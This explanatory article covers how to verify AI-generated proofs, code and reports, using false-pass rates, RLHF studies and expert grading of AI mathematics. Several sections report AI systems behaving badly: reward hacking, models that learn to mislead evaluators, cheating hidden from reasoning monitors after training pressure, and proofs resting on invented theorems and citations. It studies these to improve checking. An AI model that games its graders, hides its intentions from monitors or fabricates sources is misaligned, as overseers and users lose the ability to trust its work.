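# Verification of AI-generated work: why plausible output is weak evidence, and what external checks and accountability can establish

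## What is the difference between work that looks right and work that has been checked?

Verification of AI-generated work means checking whether the proofs, programs, reports and research results that artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce are correct. Most of the methods are older than these systems. Referees read papers, programmers run tests, laboratories repeat each other's experiments, and mathematicians have had proof-checking software for decades. But there is now more work to check. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts in one repository. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) point out in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* that this is more than human referees could read in any reasonable time. About 42% of the main results came with a version of the proof that a computer could check.

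Much of this work comes from language models, programs that learn from a very large body of text how to continue the text they are given. They answer questions this way, and may produce a proof when given a theorem. AI agents can also act. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines them as systems that make plans, work through tasks with many steps and interact with their surroundings, for example by creating files or delegating to other agents, with little or no human oversight. A system can fit either description and still produce wrong output.

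A reader who wants to know whether a theorem holds might have a fluent written proof that nobody has checked, or a proof that Lean has accepted. Lean is a proof assistant. The author writes the proof as code, and the computer checks that each step follows the rules of logic (*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, 2026).

*An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (Enomoto, 2026) went roughly from looking right to having been checked in a few weeks. The paper concerns a counting problem in algebra, where two ways of collecting the same objects always seem to give equally many collections of each size. AI systems contributed to most of the proofs and drafted or revised almost all of the prose. The paper also went through several independent AI reviews. On 31 July Enomoto asked GPT-5.6-Sol, one of the models, to translate it into Lean. By the next day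 the translation had exposed gaps in the arguments for sizes three and four that none of the reviews had found. The model then repaired both arguments.

*Plausibility* is how right a piece of work looks to a reader who has not checked it. A *check* is any procedure whose outcome depends on whether the work is right, and not only on how it looks. A check is *external* if the producer of the work does not control the outcome. An agent that writes a program and then tests it with its own tests has carried out a check of sorts, but it can always write easier tests. If the customer holds the tests and the agent cannot edit them, the check is external.

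The most important mistake a check can make here is to pass wrong work, and the *false-pass rate* is the share of wrong work that it passes. This rate describes the check as people actually carry it out, which may be worse than the check on paper. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) includes human error in its mathematics and gives the example of an organiser reviewing a conference schedule, who may misread a correct time comparison. A false-pass rate that leaves out such errors is too low.

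### Claim, artefact and verdict

People say "we verified it" about different things, which Eigner and colleagues separate. The *claim* is what the author asserts. The *artefact* is what the tool actually tests, such as a formal theorem, a statistical script or a simulation model. The *verdict* is what the tool reports about the artefact, such as "proof accepted" or "p < 0.05".

Suppose an AI agent drafts a report for a delivery firm that says "Deliveries became faster after the new warehouse opened in March." As support, the agent adds a formula to the firm's spreadsheet that checks whether the average of column D is lower after March, and the formula returns TRUE. But column D holds the delivery times that the firm promised its customers. The actual times are in column E, and they got longer. Colleagues who re-ran the formula would get TRUE every time, because it compares the promised times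 correctly, even though the claim about deliveries is false.

A reliable tool gives the right verdict on an artefact, but it doesn't establish that the artefact matches the claim. An artefact is *faithful* if it states the same thing as the claim it stands for, which for Eigner and colleagues means the same objects, conditions and conclusion, down to the quantitative detail. Had the agent written "Promised delivery times became shorter after March", the same formula would have been a faithful test, and the pass would have been evidence for the claim. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) makes it a rule for automated checking that a successful check verifies a claim only if the claim states exactly the fact tested. Its records can also tie a piece of evidence to a particular sheet and cell, so a reader can find the column but still has to check what it contains.

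The mismatch can be much harder to see than a wrong column. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) describes a tool, ARATest, that turns the claims of research papers into properties a computer can test. For example, a paper might claim that its result survives a change of random seed, the number a program uses to generate its supposedly random choices. If a test run failed to change the seed, it would report that the property holds without having tested it, so the tool has to confirm that the seed changed before counting a pass.

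Sometimes the claim itself is ambiguous. Eigner and colleagues gave their own toolchain the statement that the maximum of x·e^(−x) for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.36788. Lean accepted a proof that the statement is false when "0.37" is read as exactly 37/100, and another that it is true when "0.37" is read as a figure rounded to two places. Both results are correct, and which one bears on the author's claim depends on what the author meant. Eigner and colleagues leave that decision to the person responsible for the claim, which seems the only sensible choice, since no computation on the artefact can recover an intention that the statement left open.

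A failure can also establish more than a pass. Take the claim that every parcel arrived within three days. One late parcel refutes it for good, but five hundred punctual parcels don't prove it, because the next may be late. *From Prose to Properties* proves this asymmetry for its own verdicts on universal claims, and so treats a pass as support only for the cases checked. However, the late parcel may be a typing error in the spreadsheet, which would be a fault in the artefact and wouldn't refute the claim. For this reason, ARATest reports violations as warnings and leaves the user to decide whether the original work has a defect.

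### How much a pass should raise confidence

How far a pass should move a reader depends on three quantities. Let b be the share of work that is right before any checking, s the share of right work that passes the check, and f the false-pass rate. Then

P(right given pass) = b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)·f)

The top of the fraction is the right work that passes. The bottom is everything that passes, right or wrong.

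Suppose that 300 of 1,000 pieces of AI-generated work are right (b = 0.3) and that 285 of those 300 pass the check (s = 0.95). If the only check is that the work looks right, most of the 700 wrong pieces will pass too, because a language model writes fluently whether or not the content is correct. If 80% of them pass, for example (f = 0.8), that is 560 wrong pieces, and a piece that has passed has about a 34% chance of being right, hardly better than the 30% before the check. With f = 0.05, only 35 wrong pieces pass, and the chance rises to about 89%.

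| False-pass rate f | Right pieces that pass | Wrong pieces that pass | Share of passing work that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 285 | 665 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 285 | 560 | 34% |
| 0.05 | 285 | 35 | 89% |
| 0.01 | 285 | 7 | 98% |

In the top row, right and wrong work pass equally often, so the check is worthless. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives the same formula in terms of odds, where a pass multiplies the odds that the work is right by s/f. In this example, looking right multiplies the odds by about 1.2, while the check with f = 0.05 multiplies them by 19. Improving s does little by comparison. If the check with f = 0.05 passed all right work, the 89% would rise only to about 90%. Rejecting right work wastes effort, but the value of a check depends mainly on how often it rejects wrong work.

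Philosophers of science reached a similar conclusion in a different way. Mayo (2025) holds in *Severe Testing* that data are evidence for a hypothesis only to the extent that it passed a test that probably would have found it false if it were false. Mayo belongs to a school of statistics that generally declines to assign probabilities to hypotheses, so this school would not apply the formula above to a single scientific theory. The difficulty is smaller for a large batch of AI-generated work, because b is a proportion of the batch. Under both approaches, the question to ask of a check is how often it would have passed this work if the work were wrong.

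The starting share b also matters a good deal, as a trial at Google DeepMind shows. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran an AI agent on 700 problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). The agent included an AI verifier that judged the solutions in ordinary language and accepted 212. Mathematicians could give a definite grade to 200 of these, and found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 (31.5%) technically correct. Today's models are stronger, so the figure is no guide to how they perform. It is close to the 34% in the example, but a share this low doesn't show that the verifier was useless, because the share also depends on b.

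The verifier may still have been a fairly good filter. Suppose that the agent's attempts at the other 488 problems were all wrong (Feng and colleagues do not give this figure). Then the verifier passed 137 of 625 wrong solutions, a false-pass rate of about 22%, and all 63 correct ones. More than two thirds of what it passed was wrong because only about one attempt in eleven was right. A check that works well on routine work can therefore pass mostly wrong solutions on hard problems, and its users may not notice the change.

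Only 13 of the 63 correct solutions answered the question Erdős intended. The others solved a misread or badly worded version of the problem, often a trivial one. Counting only those 13 as good work lowers the share of good work among the 200 from 31.5% to 6.5%, so it matters whether s (the share of good work) and f (the false-pass rate) refer to the artefact or to the claim. Lean's false-pass rate may be close to zero for formal proofs, but it is higher for the claims people attach to those proofs, by an amount that depends on how many of the formal statements misstate the claims.

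The formula also treats f as one fixed number, but *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that it varies from case to case. An average of 5% could mean that every wrong piece has a one-in-twenty chance of slipping through. It could also mean that the check catches every error except one kind, which accounts for 5% of the wrong work. A second, independent run of the check cuts the rate to 0.25% in the first situation, but in the second the rate stays at 5% no matter how many times the check is run.

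Where errors do not coincide in this way, a few weak checks can together provide strong evidence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a running score that starts at 1. If each check has at most a 0.2 probability of passing a false claim, whatever happened in earlier checks, each pass multiplies the score by five and any failure ends the review. Three passes bring the score to 125. A reviewer who accepts only at a score of 100 or more will accept a false claim at most one time in a hundred, however the model adapts its answers. This guarantee depends on the 0.2 bound, which somebody has to justify.

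Repeated attempts can also help a producer get wrong work past a check. Suppose an agent may submit a piece up to ten times, making small changes that leave the error in place, and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of passing. A wrong piece then gets through about 40% of the time, and the 89% in the worked example falls to roughly 52%. The check itself hasn't changed, but it is no longer fully external because the producer has some control over its outcome.

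### Being right, having grounds, and answering for it

Whether a piece of work is right, whether anyone has grounds to believe it, and who answers for it are separate questions, and each has a different answer in the case of Enomoto's paper. His theorem for sizes three and four was already true in July, when the written arguments for it still had holes. Formalisation gave people a new reason to believe it, though this took longer than the first Lean version suggested. On 9 August, a comparison with the manuscript showed that two branches of the main theorem in Lean still relied on assumptions the paper did not make. Further work removed these assumptions by the next day.

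The grounds for believing a claim can also be stronger or weaker. Enomoto's computer calculations confirm his conjecture for whole families of cases. In the largest single case, which has more than six billion collections of one kind, the counts agree at all 141 possible sizes. These results are a good reason to expect the conjecture to be true, but nobody has proved it in full.

Enomoto takes sole responsibility for every statement in the paper, including those an AI proved and wrote up. *Accountability* here means that an identifiable person or body must answer for the work and faces consequences if it is wrong. Feng and colleagues hold that only humans can bear this responsibility, so they want people to write mathematics papers even when the AI's text is entirely correct. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) calls for mathematicians who report a result obtained with a language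 model to also supply a formalisation that a computer can check. This would require whoever answers for the work to also provide grounds for believing it.

Without such a rule, a person can be accountable for work without having checked it. The manager who signs the delivery firm's report answers for the sentence about faster deliveries, whether or not she ever opened the spreadsheet. Her signature doesn't change what is in column D, but having to sign may give her a reason to look at it first.

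## Why does convincing AI output say so little about its quality?

The worked example in the previous section only assumed that 80% of wrong pieces look right to a reader, but there are good reasons to expect a high false-pass rate when the only check on AI-generated work is how it looks. Some come from how companies train language models, and others from how much effort good writing used to take and how people read.

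### Why models guess

Language models first learn to continue text, in a stage called *pretraining*. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur in almost every document, so models learn them well. A person's birthday can't be predicted from their name, and a model learns little from a date mentioned in a single obituary. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all of them wrong.

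The usual name for plausible false statements like these is *hallucinations*. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically why pretraining tends to produce them even if the training text contains no errors. They compare producing statements with a task that is in some ways easier, telling valid statements from errors. Suppose that someone mixes equal numbers of valid statements and random errors and uses the model to sort them, counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. If this sorts a share c of the statements wrongly, then

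error rate of the model's own output ≥ 2c − V/E − δ

V and E are the numbers of valid and erroneous answers to a question. The last term, δ, measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, which pretraining normally keeps small. For a birthday, V/E is tiny because 364 of 365 dates are wrong. If the model has learned nothing about the date, the sorting is no better than a coin toss, so c is about 1/2 and nearly every date the model gives will be wrong. For spelling, c is close to zero, so the formula gives no reason to expect mistakes.

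Most facts lie somewhere between these extremes. Kalai and colleagues make a rough estimate of the minimum error rate from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. Their approach builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, a newly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Pretraining is best at removing errors that anyone can see, such as misspellings and broken sentences, and worst at removing errors about arbitrary facts, such as a person's birthday. A sentence with the wrong birthday is as well written as one with the right birthday, so a reader who judges by appearance can't tell them apart.

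*Post-training*, the later stages of training, could teach a model to answer "I don't know" when a guess is likely to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, discourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of the 100 questions on a test. Model A answers "I don't know" to the other 40, while model B guesses and gets 10 of them right.

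| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score if a wrong answer costs nothing | Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Model B | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 |

Under the usual grading, B scores ten points higher than A, although B gave 30 false answers and A gave none. A developer who trains for the higher score will end up with something like B. The grading also favours precise guesses, since "30 September" can earn the point and "sometime in autumn" usually can't. A precise date also makes a guess look more like knowledge.

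Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only if p, the chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. The usual grading is equivalent to t = 0, where even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is worth making. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

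Hallucination isn't inevitable on this account. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a fixed list and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know". Models have also improved since they wrote, and the commentator thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), reads Google's safety report on that model as showing that hallucinations are down. But even when a model makes fewer errors, the remaining ones may be just as hard to spot.

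### What happens when approval becomes the target

Developers also train models directly on human approval. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers adjust the first model to produce outputs with higher predicted ratings. But the ratings only record how good an output looked to the rater.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect of RLHF on small models of the time. Some models answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for their choices, while others wrote programs. Thirty-five evaluators experienced in reading long passages had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups saw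 outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct judgements.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing two very simple tests, as a stand-in for human approval | 29.6% | 47.9% |

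Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The last two columns show the false-pass rate, f, which is the share of wrong answers that people accepted after checking them for a few minutes. A pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right by s/f, where s is the share of right answers they accept. If s stayed the same, the rise in f from 41.0% to 65.1% cut that multiplier by more than a third.

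After the training, wrong outputs were harder to recognise, even though the evaluators tried at least as hard. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on the ones written after the training and wrote slightly more tests. Before the training, an argument for a wrong answer might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more persuasive. One evaluator cited an argument's made-up statistics as a reason for agreeing with it.

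The later programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs could pass all of those tests. One program that did so passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests for its problem. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but evaluators could easily find its mistake.

Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding actual correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. So the damage came from rewarding approval where it differed from correctness, not from the training method alone.

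The models in this study are far weaker than current ones, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to current models. But later work has found the same problem when models are trained to meet other targets. Companies now do much of their training on tasks graded by software, and a model can learn to score well without doing the task, which is called *reward hacking*. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic stopped changing its training tasks for about a month to review them. More than 10% of the task environments in use had problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks or wrong settings, according to the Japanese site ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化* (2026).

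Anthropic's researchers then deliberately trained a version of their model Claude on flawed tasks. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026), this version cheated on graded tasks. Elsewhere it was no worse than the regular model, unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and put a grader in plain view. Someone who had only chatted with it would have had little reason to distrust its test results.

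The best current models do this much less. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, the reward hacking rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and above 10% for several other developers' models, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026).

A reader who can't judge an answer might check the reasoning that many models write out first. This can help, but training can also make the reasoning less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google's October account of its safety work on that model, gives an example. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

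The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, so anyone monitoring it by counting open mentions would have seen a large improvement. Yet signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the signs in the solutions fairly measure the number of hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

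Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, which is evidence that the penalty caused the drop. OpenAI had found the same pattern earlier, as Landymore reported in *OpenAI Scientists' Efforts to Make an AI Lie and Cheat Less Backfired* (2025). A model that lost reward for stating its intention to cheat stopped stating it but kept cheating.

### Polish used to cost effort

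Readers could once also infer something about the person who produced a work from its polish. In 1973, the economist Michael Spence explained how an action that takes effort or money can convey such information. His main example was education, but job applications also illustrate the idea.

Suppose an employer wants to hire a careful programmer but can't tell careful applicants from careless ones. Tailoring a proposal to the job raises an applicant's expected earnings by $40. Careful applicants understand the job quickly and can write such a proposal in time worth $20 to them, while careless applicants would need time worth $80. Only careful applicants will therefore tailor their proposals, so the employer can use tailoring as a check on carefulness with a false-pass rate of zero, even if the proposals contain nothing useful.

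Now suppose writing software cuts both costs to a tenth, to $2 and $8. Careless applicants still pay four times as much, but a tailored proposal is now worthwhile for everyone. All the applicants send one, so the false-pass rate rises from zero to 100% even if nobody lies. Careful applicants lose out too, because their proposals no longer set them apart.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found something similar on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a short proposal and a price. For coding jobs, they used a language model to measure how closely each proposal fitted the job post, and click data to see how long the applicant had spent on it. Before language models came into wide use, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved an applicant's chances as much as lowering the price by $26, a considerable amount given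 that the bids they studied ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because more tailored proposals tended to take more effort, and applicants who put in more effort were more likely to complete the job successfully.

After language models arrived, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a hired freelancer would complete the job. Among proposals written with the AI tool that the site introduced in April 2023, the more tailored ones tended to have taken less effort, so an employer who still read tailoring as a sign of effort would have been misled.

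To estimate what this does to hiring, Galdin and Silbert used the earlier data to model the market, then simulated what would happen if written proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This is an extreme case, since real proposals may still carry some information. The simulated employers could still see characteristics such as a freelancer's reputation on the site, but these didn't help much because they explained only about 3% of the estimated variation in ability.

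Unlike the reader of a job application, the reader of a report cares more about whether the document is right than about how able its author is. But readers of reports have relied on the same connection. Fahn and Li, of the University of Hong Kong, describe length, polish and coherence as imperfect but informative signals of effort within organisations until AI made them easy to produce. They add that firms tend to reward people for the documents they produce, while checking a document is slow and largely invisible. An employee who submits a polished draft without checking it may therefore be responding rationally to the firm's incentives.

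### How people read

People also tend to believe a statement more when it is easy to read. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easier or harder to read against the background. Participants judged the easily legible statements true more often than chance would predict, but not the less legible ones, even though colour had no bearing on whether the statements were true. The experiment used short statements, so we can't infer from it how much a well-organised page adds to the credibility of a long argument. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies, closer to the case of AI output, in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long.

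Fluent text can hide an error even when the authors are careful and the error is easy to check. Kalai and colleagues list example penalties of 1, 2 and 9 points for thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, but their formula gives 3 for the threshold of 0.75. The other two figures are correct, and a reader who doesn't do the division has no particular reason to question the 2.

In *Theorist Toolbox*, the economist Moran Koren (2026) describes a larger example from using AI to write economic theory. Koren gave three arrangements of AI models the same open problem, which was to design incentives that would discourage students and teachers from manipulating grades. In the first arrangement, one model wrote a complete proof in a single pass, following strict style rules, with no second opinion or numerical check. In the second, one model proposed results, another tried to refute them, and Koren decided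 which objections were sound. The third was a team of agents that had to mark every gap in its arguments, with a reviewer that could reject parts of the work.

The single pass produced the most finished-looking paper, which Koren describes as ready for a referee. The pair's paper looked somewhat less finished, and the team's looked the least finished, with gaps marked in the text and one part of the project written off as a failure. But the single pass's results had been checked least well, while the pair's and the team's had been checked about equally well.

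The second model refuted three claims that Koren had initially believed. One was that a certain property held in every case, when it held only on average. Another was that a system of payments to teachers would balance its own budget, when no smooth system could do so while still giving every teacher a dominant reason to grade honestly. Koren thinks a model working in a single pass would have presented claims like these as theorems. The strict style rules did lead the first model to state some limits of its proof, but a model can only report problems it has detected.

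Koren explicitly presents this as a demonstration on three papers, not a measurement. The three runs also tackled different sides of the problem, so they differed in more than the amount of checking. The papers are ranked by how much checking they had received, not by how many errors they contained, and the polished paper may well be correct. But a reader couldn't have told from its polish that nobody else had checked it.

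### What appearance can still tell a reader

How work looks is still some evidence of its quality. In the study by Wen and colleagues, students rejected about 70% of the wrong programs produced before the feedback training and about half of those produced after it. They could run the code, which helps, but they also caught some errors by reading it, for instance by looking for places where a program might read past the end of a list. An attentive reader can also find contradictions between two paragraphs without any outside information. But reading the sentence about faster deliveries can't reveal the wrong column in the delivery firm's spreadsheet.

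Looking wrong can also be much stronger evidence than looking right. In the earlier example, 30% of all pieces were right, compared with 34% of those that looked right and about 10% of those that looked wrong. So it makes sense to read the work first and discard what is obviously bad, as long as passing this stage is treated as only weak evidence that the work is right.

Experts should be able to judge more from how a piece of work looks than other people can. A dispatcher who knows that the vans were stuck in roadworks all spring would doubt the claim about faster deliveries, while a stranger would see nothing odd about it. If an expert accepted 40% of wrong pieces instead of 80%, about half of the accepted work would be right, compared with 34%. Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators of different skill, so their study doesn't show how large this advantage is.

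A model's convincing answers can usually be right even if looking convincing is no evidence that an answer is right. Suppose 95% of a model's answers to everyday questions are right, and its wrong answers look just as convincing as its right ones. Then 95% of its convincing answers will be right too. Someone who has learned from experience to trust those answers is relying on the model's record with everyday questions, and how convincing an answer looks adds nothing to that record. The record may not apply when they ask something much harder, but the answer will probably look just as convincing.

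## How often does convincing AI work fail expert inspection?

To find out how reliable AI systems are on hard questions, experts have to examine finished work without already knowing which pieces are right. In mathematics, a project called First Proof organises such inspections. Its contributors supply research problems they have solved but not yet published, so the solutions can't have been in a model's training data.

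The first round, in February 2026, was informal. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) shared ten problems, and anyone could try any AI system on them. Public models confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI also tried the problems, mostly with a model still in training. It first thought at least five of its solutions were probably correct, then six. Mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of the six. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that some of the solutions were nearly impossible to check. It was also hard to tell how much of the work humans had done.

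### Thirty-nine proofs under review

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, in which the organisers ran the systems themselves and recruited 30 expert referees. Four systems had 24 hours for ten new problems, with no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were *harnesses*, programs that call existing models many times and use further calls to check the answers. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, while Princeton's Momus used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. ProofCouncil lost one solution to a technical fault, which left 39 solutions across the four systems.

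Each solution was labeled with a random animal name, so the two or three referees who read it didn't know which system had written it. Editors then combined the referees' reports into a single grade. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Revisions counted as minor if a mathematician in the field could fix any errors so reliably that nobody would need to review the fix. A correct proof could not fail because of poor writing or missing citations.

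| Problem | ProofCouncil | UCLA harness | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | Minor revisions | Minor revisions | Minor revisions | Reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | Minor revisions | Minor revisions | Minor revisions | Reject |
| 3. Discrete probability | Minor revisions | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 4. Metric geometry | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
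| 5. Stochastic equations | Flawless | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 6. Lattice theory | No solution | Flawless | Flawless | Reject |
| 7. Combinatorial topology | Flawless | Minor revisions | Flawless | Minor revisions |
| 8. Matroids | Reject | Major revisions | Reject | Reject |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Minor revisions | Minor revisions | Minor revisions | Reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | Major revisions | Reject | Major revisions | Reject |
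| **Passed** | 6 of 9 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed (44%), three needed major revisions, and the editors rejected 19. Seven problems received at least one passing solution. The Momus team reported that technical faults had corrupted its run. Without Momus, 16 of 29 solutions passed (55%). Because some grades were close calls, Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives ProofCouncil's score as six or seven and ChatGPT's as four or five.

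At least five of the rejected solutions were openly presented as partial or as having a gap, so not all of the failures were meant to convince. Exactly half of the other 34 solutions passed. None of those five came from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, whose prompt from OpenAI told it not to return until it had a complete proof. This instruction may have made it less likely to state that a proof was incomplete.

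### Where the errors were

The referees repeatedly found that the systems worked through routine steps in meticulous detail but rushed the hardest one, either calling it a standard argument or citing a paper that didn't contain the result. ChatGPT's solution to Problem 8, for example, was mostly clear, but it covered the crucial step in one vague paragraph that cited important works unrelated to it.

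ChatGPT's answer to Problem 4 relies on a theorem that it invented and attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. The answer follows easily from this theorem, which is essentially the statement ChatGPT was supposed to prove.

The error in its solution to Problem 5 was subtler. The model cited a genuine result as holding everywhere, but the result holds only "almost everywhere", meaning that it can fail on a negligible set. The proof depended on this difference, and Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have had trouble finding the mistake.

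The harnesses' extra checking didn't always help. On Problem 3, both the UCLA harness and ChatGPT relied on two intermediate results that apparently don't appear in the sources they cited. The referees found an explicit counterexample to the UCLA harness's version of one of these results.

This pattern makes spot checks misleading. Someone who verifies ten random steps of such a proof will probably find ten correct steps, because most steps are routine. It is better to find the hardest step, read it first and look up its sources, but a reader from outside the field may not know which step that is.

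The passing solutions had faults too. For Problem 2, ProofCouncil adapted a published proof by Richard Schwartz, line by line in places, without citing it. A journal would probably have rejected a human author's paper for this, but the mathematics was correct, so the solution passed.

### Which problems the systems could solve

The 56% failure rate applies only to these ten problems. Before the test, contributors had tried their candidate problems on several other models, with a 30-minute limit. None of those models solved any of the ten that the organisers kept, so the selection leaned towards problems that are hard for AI systems. However, each problem also had a known proof of at most eight pages, which excludes a lot of difficult research.

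The time people had spent on a problem was a poor guide to how well the AI systems did on it. Problem 6 came from a project that had taken its human authors four or five months, but two systems gave essentially flawless proofs within a day. Guth estimated that Problem 4 had taken him about two weeks, at a third of his working time, and all four systems failed to solve it.

Closeness to published work may be a better guide. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, said the unsolved problems tended to be further from published work (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). All three systems that solved Problem 2 translated Schwartz's proof into the new setting. Ten problems are too few to establish a rule, but a proof that goes well beyond known results probably deserves a closer reading than one that adapts them.

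In October, the organisers tested five newer systems on ten new problems. ProofCouncil, by then using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as a base model, solved nine, and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven (First Proof, 2026). A harness called MerLean solved four, Anthropic's harness Siege solved three, and Humanize, which runs on the freely downloadable model Kimi K3, solved none (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*).

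This time a wrong solution could lose a system points, much as Kalai and colleagues had proposed for benchmarks in general. Siege declined to answer five problems and got three of the other five right. Across all the systems, referees judged 23 of the 45 submitted solutions correct, so about half failed, as before. But ProofCouncil's failures fell from three of nine solutions in June to one of ten in October, while every solution from Humanize had major errors. The problems and the scoring had changed, so the June and October figures are only roughly comparable. Still, the failure rate clearly depends so much on the system that an average across all AI proofs is of little use for judging a particular proof.

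The October figures are becoming outdated because OpenAI and Anthropic now have newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. First Proof plans its next round for January 2027.

### Correct answers to the wrong question

First Proof's contributors wrote their problems for the test and could make sure the wording was clear. The Erdős problems that Google DeepMind's agent attempted came from a public database of problems drawn from decades of papers. Mathematicians graded 200 solutions, and the number that count as failures depends on what the reader wanted.

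| What the reader wants | Solutions that qualify, of 200 |
|---|---|
| Correct mathematics | 63 (31.5%) |
| An answer to the question Erdős intended | 13 (6.5%) |
| An apparently new answer to at least part of that question | 5 (2.5%) |
| An apparently new answer to all of it | 2 (1%) |

A first group of mathematicians, most of whom weren't specialists in the relevant fields, quickly cut the candidates to 27. Specialists then examined these closely and consulted outside experts when they weren't sure whether a result was new.

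Most of the 50 solutions that were correct but didn't address the intended problem came from ambiguous terms. The database's website explains its conventions, but nobody had given these explanations to the agent. For instance, the agent would use one standard meaning of "convolution" when the problem used another. Other solutions relied on copying errors on the website or mistakes in Erdős's papers. For Problem 75, the agent found a correct and non-trivial solution to the statement as Erdős had published it. The team learned that Erdős had misstated the problem only after consulting outside experts.

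Eight of the 13 good answers were not new. In five cases the agent had found an existing solution in the literature, and in three it had worked out a solution that somebody had already published. One of these problems, number 397, closely resembled a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. Feng and colleagues had counted nine apparently new results before they searched the literature thoroughly, and they warn that they may have missed earlier solutions to the remaining five as well. Their experts thought none of the five would make a research paper by itself.

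The team found this last stage harder than checking whether the proofs were correct, and even a perfect check of the proofs would not have completed it.

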